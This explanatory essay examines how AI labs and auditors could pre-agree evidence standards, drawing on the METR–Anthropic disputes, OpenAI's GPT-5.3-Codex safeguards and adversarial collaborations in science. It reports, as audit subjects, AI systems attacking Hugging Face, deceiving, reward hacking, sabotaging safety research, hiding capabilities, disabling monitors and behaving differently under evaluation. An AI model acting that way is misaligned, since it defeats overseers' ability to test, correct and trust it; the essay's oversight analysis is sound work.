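# How AI labs and auditors can agree in advance what evidence will settle a safety dispute

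## What labs and auditors disagree about, and what can be settled beforehand

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. These companies (labs, for short) publish claims about safety. For example, a lab may state that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, or that the model never worked against its developers while they were using it internally. Outside bodies check some of these claims. Here, "auditor" means any such body, whether it tests models or reviews the lab's own account, and whether or not it has legal powers.

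When a lab and an auditor disagree about a finding, they are often arguing about rules, such as which tests count, what the auditor should have seen, or what a number means. By then, each side knows which rules would favour it. If they agree on the rules before they know the results, neither can choose them to favour its own side. Advance agreement works better for some disputes than for others.

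### Who audits, and how an audit runs

METR, a non-profit funded by donations, is one of the better-known auditors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations since March 2023. Labs took part in twelve, and the other three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without company involvement. Apollo Research, Transluce and the UK government's AI Security Institute do similar work, and commercial firms such as Accenture have begun to do it too.

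An evaluation is a single test or measurement of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. The model usually takes it through a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around it. The score depends on the harness and on how much effort testers put into elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's strongest performance. The score matters because of thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the lab has said it will act differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual sequence. A lab tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the lab adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Near a threshold, a difference of a few points on one test can determine whether the lab has to take these extra steps.

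Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how an audit can run from request to publication. The two organisations agreed on a six-week assessment of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the signal that trains it). OpenAI vets the Transluce staff who will work on site. From early December 2026, those staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and can read the models' raw reasoning, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents. They may request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go to a contact person, then to executives and a board committee. Transluce writes the report, OpenAI sees it before release and may request redactions, and Transluce publishes the rest.

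The published terms are unusually frank about all this, but they don't state which results would show that OpenAI's tests work and which would show that they don't.

### Testing the model, or reading the lab's evidence

The word "audit" is used for two quite different jobs. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, calls them fact generation and evidence analysis. An auditor generating facts makes new observations, for instance by running dangerous-capability tests or trying to break into the lab's systems. An auditor analyzing evidence judges what conclusions the facts support, and most of those facts come from the lab.

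*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a clear case of evidence analysis, which the three METR staff wrote solely from Anthropic's internal report. A review of this sort assesses an argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that a February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk, but this finding left open whether the conclusion was true.

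Buck doubts that one organisation should do both jobs. The skills differ, and Buck suspects that when risks become serious, outsiders will generate only a small part of the relevant facts, so whoever weighs the whole case will be several steps removed from whoever ran any one test. Some work does involve both jobs. Buck classes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as both, and the Frontier Model Forum counts replication, in which an auditor re-runs the lab's own evaluations, as a way of confirming the lab's work, although it also produces new data.

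Whoever drafts an agreement needs to know which job it covers. With fact generation, the two sides can agree on the test before anyone runs it. With evidence analysis, the lab has often already run the tests and knows the results, so it is too late to agree on their design. The two sides can still write down what the lab's report would have to contain to be convincing and which underlying records the reviewer may check.

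### Outside assessment in late 2026

Until recently, most auditors worked from public information, or from a finished model shortly before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a stricter kind of audit, in which auditors use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify labs' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. It also proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

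At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading labs, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the lab's statements and a review of the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor could rule out material deception by the lab only at the top level. The scale is useful in a dispute because it limits what an auditor may conclude. For example, an AAL-1 audit that finds nothing wrong does not rule out that the lab hid something.

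The pledges came in September, after autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier lab to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators (outside staff who work inside the company), and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk wanted rival labs, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

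More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations answered with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for independence, several evaluators with differing views, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a lab's highly privileged employees. These are good conditions, but none requires the parties to say before testing what would count as an answer.

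On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord, which is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the 31st, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The labs have kept their September pledges unevenly. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR staff began to receive employee-like access in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said much the same of the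 whole programme, and OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. That reply is fair, but it leaves each lab and auditor to write their own standards for now.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Labs and auditors can disagree about what the claim means, which tests to use and how to set them up, who can access which data, how to interpret the results, and what consequence follows. A single dispute may involve all five. Sometimes the two sides think they disagree about the results when they actually disagree about what a word means.

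Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows how much can depend on wording. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess over four months: training did not incentivise subversion; strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) do not elicit it; models have not attempted it during internal use; and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The parties would need to agree on what makes an evaluation strong, and on whether a model that drafts a plan to disable a monitor and then drops it has attempted subversion. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use, but the claim about training can't be tested until the parties agree on how to measure incentive. They can settle all this with a page of definitions, and they have little to lose by doing so while neither knows whom the definitions will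 hurt.

Drafting an agreement cannot settle whether labs and auditors have chosen the right claims. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks the science does not yet support the current talk of verification. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that labs' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no lab's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have auditors form their own hypotheses and look for evidence in many ways. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases the whole audit on verifying or falsifying the developer's claims. Cotra's objection is strong against an agreement that confines the auditor to a list of claims, but weaker against one that fixes the test for a few claims and leaves the auditor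 free to explore beyond them.

Labs and auditors disagree about test results partly because the field has no technical standards for tests, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Suppose a lab has set a threshold at 50 solved tasks out of 100. The model solves 43 with the lab's harness and 56 with the auditor's, which allows more attempts and better tools. Neither side has made an error, but their results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If they had agreed beforehand on the harness, the number of attempts and the elicitation effort, they would have one score, or two with an agreed order of precedence. They would also need to specify which version of the model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses risks from internal use, which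 may arise long before release.

A lab and an auditor can agree on how to set up a test and still disagree in good faith about whether it measures the danger. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" hacking exercises, which may measure real offensive ability or just skill at puzzles. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (called evaluation awareness) and behave differently outside the test. The most the two sides can do in advance is record these doubts and say how much each would weaken a given result.

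Much of an auditor's access is easy to settle in a contract, which can list the models, records and people to be made available, with dates. But auditors discover some of what they need only during the audit. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and complained that OpenAI's assessors could not read the company's internal Slack messages and could speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI had approved. An unplanned conversation may reveal a document that nobody knew to list at the start. The agreement can provide for such requests by setting a deadline for the lab to answer and giving the auditor the right to report a refusal.

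Whether a lab and an auditor can settle beforehand how to read results depends on the type of evidence. If an evaluation yields a number, they can set a rule for which scores support the claim, which defeat it, and which in between are inconclusive. If the evidence is a collection of internal records, no such rule may be available. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. The two sides can also agree about the level of risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning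 threshold.

The last thing to settle is the consequence, which is simple on paper: if the result is X, the lab delays release, or adds a safeguard and tests again. Enforcing this is harder. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", among them a duty to fix what the testers find. Gyges writes, more harshly, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Better drafting does not remove this limit on voluntary arrangements, but publishing the commitment does at least make it obvious when a lab breaks it. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. These could compel labs to act if the law attached duties to the findings.

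### Three practices to borrow

Scientists and courts faced these problems long before AI labs did. In pre-registration, a researcher records and dates the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before knowing the results. Readers can then compare the finished paper with the plan and see any deviation. Pre-registration mostly addresses disagreements about the claim, the tests and how to interpret the results.

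In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect different results design a study together. Each says beforehand which outcome would count against their own view. This makes it harder for those whose predictions fail to dismiss the study, because they helped design it.

Case management is a court's or tribunal's control of the issues, evidence and timetable before a hearing. The parties must say what they dispute, exchange documents by set dates and, in many cases, have their experts meet and list the points on which they differ. A judge can rule on a refusal to disclose, whereas in the Transluce pilot a complaint about such a refusal can go no higher than a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

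## Three disputes in which the terms had not been settled

Agreed terms would have helped in three disputes from 2026. The longest, between METR and Anthropic, was about a single number, and both sides used largely the same data.

### Had AI doubled Anthropic's rate of progress?

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of them concerns AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D), since a company whose models help build their successors may develop them faster than anyone can check them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. The threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to R&D. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the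 research, rather than to growth in compute (processing power) or other inputs.

The threshold was fairly new when Anthropic applied it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models as of 15 July, lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among the company's policy changes since the previous report.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differ. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator,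 and argued that calling this roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two.

Both descriptions fit 1.97, and Anthropic's was literally correct. But nobody can measure research progress to within 0.03, so it hardly mattered which side of two the estimate fell on. Readers needed the sentence admitting that the company might already be past two, which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic included only in the private version. That omission is a better reason to criticize the August report than the rounding.

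METR published its review on 5 November and found that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. With an indicator at 1.97, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have ruled that out, or how METR could have made a stronger claim.

On the same day, METR published a separate estimate for October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, so this was evidence analysis, though with far more evidence than usual. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.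 That conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which someone can state clearly and grade.

The part of the case that outsiders can follow rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa and Bot Mutiny report these figures from METR:

| What METR estimated | Estimate | Range or qualification |
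|---|---|---|
| Overall speed-up on well-specified tasks | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team |
| Speed-up in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI speed-up under other choices of analysis | no single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI speed-up with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR offered two explanations for the gap |
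| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | about 80% | a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

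The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, a sceptic could see one jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR, that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first is right, part of the acceleration is an artefact. Dates also matter, because a rate is a change in score over time. METR had the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees, and someone using public launch dates will get a different trend line.

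The baseline was also unsettled. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it is. A comparison with the fastest earlier rate would then give a figure below METR's. But if AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and its ratio too low. People who reported the finding also disagreed about what the baseline was. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compared the new pace with that of a year earlier, and Cotra compared it with the preceding twelve months.

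Anthropic's August claim used yet another comparison. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The threshold instead compares the current pace with the past pace. METR's central figures for October put progress at 2 times the old rate, with 80% of the increase due to AI. Without AI, the rate would then have been 1.2 times the old one, so the speed-up from AI is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. On those figures, Anthropic could correctly have repeated "not yet by a factor of 2" in October even though its overall pace had doubled. (This estimate is rough. If new ideas are getting harder to find, the rate without AI would have been lower than 1.2 times the old one, and the speed-up from AI would be larger.) The policy's second condition doesn't resolve this, at least in Cotra's summary,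 because "plausibly attributable" could mean that AI accounts for all of the doubling or for most of it.

People can also mean the speed at which researchers get through their own work, and that number is much bigger. Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October, and on average they put the speed-up from the company's best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that a figure of this size is nonetheless what one should expect if progress has doubled, and the argument goes in three steps:

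1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth, for a total of two. To reach a total of four with compute growing as before, algorithms must contribute three units. They have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the likely figure at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up.
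2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a simple formula where output grows with the square root of each. If compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

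Cotra calls this very uncertain, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute have equal weight. Still, it shows how someone at Anthropic could honestly report a speed-up of 12, 3 or 2 in the same month, depending on whether the question was about people, algorithms or models.

In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what followed. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall pace of progress and on its expectations for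 future models, not on anything it had seen in its current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

The word "expect" in the policy makes that possible. It also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without saying whether METR had been right about July. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report and saw only the public version, thinks the evidence in it shows the threshold had already been crossed. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. By November the two sides were close to agreeing on the substance but still disputed the August wording.

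Mowshowitz takes a more cynical view of thresholds in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expecting a lab to change or otherwise ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. The November filing is some evidence against this, because Anthropic didn't wait even though its view of its current models would have allowed it to.

The two sides lacked an agreed measure. Anthropic had set the multiple at two but, going by Cotra's summary, had not specified the index, the models to include, the exact baseline period or the share of the speed-up that AI must account for. A paragraph written in July could have covered all of these, along with a rule for results close to two. But METR drew its conclusions from much more than AECI, including a good deal of evidence that Anthropic later redacted, and a definition tied to one index would have excluded the rest. A reasonable compromise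 would make the index the default and let either side rely on other evidence if it specifies the kind beforehand.

### Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before, in two reviews from the spring of 2026. Both reviews concerned reports on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In both, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but objected to the reasoning behind it.

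METR's March review covered Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which addresses the danger that the model might contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against its developers' intentions. Anthropic gave METR a version of the report with five passages that are not in the public one. It also shared a draft of an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and answered more than two dozen questions.

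So the disagreement was mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, i.e. how likely Anthropic's tests were to catch misaligned behaviour if the model was prone to it, rather than a lack of documents. METR saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results, in which case a clean result would be weak evidence that the model was aligned. METR also pointed to some misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed. This second point seems stronger, because it shows that the tests did miss things, whereas evaluation awareness is only a reason they might. But the missed behaviours were mild, so nobody can infer from them how often the tests would miss something serious.

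METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this judgment because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR and Anthropic had not agreed on how sensitive the assessment needed to be. They could have decided beforehand to plant known misbehaviours in a test model, and to trust a clean result only if the assessment caught most of them. Or they could have set a rate of evaluation awareness above which both would discount the results. Without such a standard, METR could always say that awareness might have spoiled the tests, and Anthropic had no result to point to in reply. In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic still lists among the limitations of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

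METR's May review covered the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. Anthropic drew on several kinds of unpublished internal evidence, but the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

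METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this one. In summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With a sample of 16, one answer is about 6% of the total.

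METR also made a broader objection, that Anthropic had argued about the full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before automating it. By August, the two were arguing about that kind of speed-up.

METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. On the evidence in the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, namely METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The evaluations are much stronger evidence, because a company that had automated part of its research might well keep quiet about it.

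An agreement could have set the minimum evidence for the claim and a cut-off date for that evidence. METR recommended a bigger sample, different framing, finer-grained answers and other indicators that would give earlier warning. These would have been just as easy to ask for before Anthropic ran the survey, and more useful. A cut-off date matters because METR judged Anthropic's argument on what the company had in February, but judged the conclusion on what everyone knew by May. METR said this openly, but a reader who sees only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" will think better of the February report than METR did.

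METR issued each review in two versions because the text under review kept changing. For the *Sabotage Risk Report*, it reviewed a version dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March. In May it again published an original review and an updated one. Each time it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the newer text, though perhaps not in the same words, and promised a further review if other changes materially affected its opinion. It told readers to rely on the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it, and listed the differences in an appendix.

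Publishing both reviews was sensible. If METR had published only the updated review, readers might never have learned what was wrong with the first version of the report. If it had published only the original, Anthropic could have replied that the criticisms were out of date. But readers had to keep track of two reports and two reviews, and the public text could still change again. This would have been simpler with a short clause that required the auditor to review the text as it stood on a named date and the lab to publish any later revision as a marked-up list of changes.

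### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework commits OpenAI to putting safeguards in place before it releases any model it rates "high" in one of the framework's risk areas. Sam Altman posted that this was the first OpenAI model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. But in the system card OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, and that it was treating the model as High and activating the associated safeguards.

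Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law (Fortune, 2026). For models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework provides for special safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI had announced other measures, such as automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, but these would mostly help against people misusing the model.

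OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that a high cybersecurity rating did not by itself require the extra safeguards. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI's drafters may well have meant that from the start. But OpenAI published its clarification together with the model, when it already knew which reading the release would satisfy, so outsiders can't tell whether it had always intended that reading or adopted it for convenience. If OpenAI had published the same sentence a few months earlier, the Midas Project could still have argued that the rule was too weak, but could hardly have argued that OpenAI had broken it. The stakes are also higher than in an argument between researchers, because the California law prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

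The missing term was the condition that triggers the extra safeguards. It would also have helped to say whether OpenAI has all the same duties for a model it treats as High out of caution as for one shown to be High. No drafter will foresee every ambiguity, so an agreement should also have a default for unclear duties, such as applying the stricter reading until both sides, or a neutral third party, have settled the wording. Labs can fairly object that this default discourages precautionary labels. OpenAI labeled the model High without proof that it was, and a company will be slower to do that if it expects the strictest reading of every duty attached to the label.

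## Designing the decisive test together with an opponent

METR told Anthropic that its staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse after Anthropic had already run it. In an adversarial collaboration, an opponent makes objections like these while there is still time to act on them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each side states what it predicts.
2. The two sides look for a result on which their predictions differ.
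3. They agree on the design of a study and on an arbiter, who settles disputes between them and often collects the data.
4. Each side says beforehand what it would concede if the result went against it.

Forecasters call a question a "crux" if its answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. A question on which the two sides predict different answers isn't useful if neither side would change its view after learning the answer.

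Pre-registration alone doesn't ensure a fair test, because a researcher can pre-register an unfair one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that even a large experiment that varies many conditions at once may measure the important things badly if nobody with a competing view helps to design it.

### Where the rules come from

Psychology's first adversarial collaboration seems to have been the one in 1988 between Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Latham's experiments suggested that people at work perform about as well when a manager assigns a goal as when they help set it, while Erez's suggested that taking part matters. Edwin Locke, whom both trusted, mediated.

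*It Was Science at Its Best*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how Latham and Erez went about this. Each went through the other's studies, and then they met with Locke to list differences that might explain the conflict. They found five, several of which they might never have noticed alone. One was the wording of the instructions. Latham thanked people for taking part and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez only gave them a score to reach and a time limit.

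Latham, Erez and Locke ran four experiments and found that the conflicting results came mainly from how the experimenter presented an assigned goal. It worked as well as a shared goal if the experimenter "sold" it, and worse if the experimenter only announced it. The two research programmes had disagreed largely because of a few friendly sentences, which researchers can easily leave out of a published method. Differences between harnesses can mislead labs and auditors in the same way.

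Daniel Kahneman arrived at the idea separately. In a lecture, Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, traced it to experiments designed some forty years earlier with Anne Treisman, Kahneman's wife, when the two of them disagreed. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented the method as new, until Locke told them about the 1988 paper. They also published a set of rules, based on an earlier protocol of Kahneman's. In shortened form:

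1. Before you write a critique of a rival's work, consider proposing joint research. If the differences run deep, ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
2. Agree on the details of a first study. Name the results that would change your mind at least a little, and say how you would interpret results you don't expect. The arbiter records this, so that nobody can misremember it later.
3. If you disagree about unpublished data, include a replication.
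4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
5. Write a single article together. Where you still disagree, write separate discussions of a length fixed beforehand.
6. Leave the data in the arbiter's control. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened.
7. Work quickly, to agreed deadlines.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

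The fourth rule is the least obvious and probably the most useful. Because people who dislike a result become very good at seeing what was wrong with the study, the rule lets them test their objections in a second experiment instead of writing a rebuttal.

### An extra experiment for each side

The 2001 study illustrates these rules. It examined a well-known puzzle about Linda, a woman who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people think it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call it the conjunction effect.

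In the Linda problem, people judge that a woman who is described like a feminist is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed that people make this error because they judge by resemblance. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was partly responsible. In "we invited friends and colleagues", it means everyone in either group, and some people might read "bank tellers and feminists" in the same way. Hertwig proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the effect would vanish. Kahneman accepted the phrase as a fair test and predicted that the effect would remain.

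Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Different groups of participants saw different descriptions and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit them. The effect had occurred if the average estimate for the combined description was significantly higher than the average for "bank tellers".

| Description of Linda | Experiment 1: one unrelated category alongside | Experiment 2: nothing alongside | Experiment 3: five other categories, ranked first |
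|---|---|---|---|
| "bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The groups averaged about 108 people in the first experiment, 96 in the second and 40 in the third. Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Hertwig used the extra experiment to remove the unrelated category (high school teachers), and the effect disappeared with the wording "and are" but not with "and", as he had originally predicted. The effect returned after Kahneman added more categories.

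None of the three had expected the other categories to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that in some conditions people stop judging by resemblance. Neither gave up his main position. Mellers and colleagues argued that a collaboration should be judged by whether it yields surprising results and new hypotheses to test, not by whether it ends in agreement. That standard seems fair here, even if it was convenient for people who still disagreed, because separate papers would probably have missed the finding.

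It also left a precise question for others to test. Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda again, and no support for the idea that ambiguity explains it.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscientists, tried the method on a much larger scale to test two theories of consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it widely. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Dehaene and Tononi both put their names to the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol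 for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which was published before the final results.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the outcome. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 participants clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography (which picks up the brain's magnetic fields), and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of the other 34, who had epilepsy. The two camps had already agreed which predictions were critical to each theory and which results would count as a pass or a fail.

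| What the study measured | Integrated information camp predicted | Workspace camp predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | Mostly the back; the front adds nothing | The front as well | Both revealed the type of image; only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| How the brain holds an image | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it goes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked duration, enough to pass; none of 655 at the front showed both bursts |
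| Which regions synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front with areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The registered measure supported neither; an exploratory one fitted the workspace camp better |

So each camp failed a test it had called critical. The workspace camp couldn't easily blame insensitive equipment for the missing second burst, because the same methods found second bursts in visual areas and strong first bursts at the front of the brain.

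Neither camp gave up its theory. According to Science's *'Adversarial' search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (2023), three neutral judges who had helped design the experiment gave integrated information theory a qualified victory when the team first presented results in June 2023, but the workspace camp rejected the verdict. By 2025 the consortium had declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

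Tononi's camp wrote that the results supported the theory overall, and offered several reasons for the missing synchrony. The patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. The synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than the camp had predicted. The analysts had also chosen electrodes by a looser rule than the registered one. This last complaint deserves the most attention because the looser rule departed from the agreed plan, whereas the frequency range was the camp's own prediction. Ferrante and colleagues had relaxed the rule because coverage was sparse, and they report similar results when they kept to electrodes that responded to the images, which partly answers the complaint.

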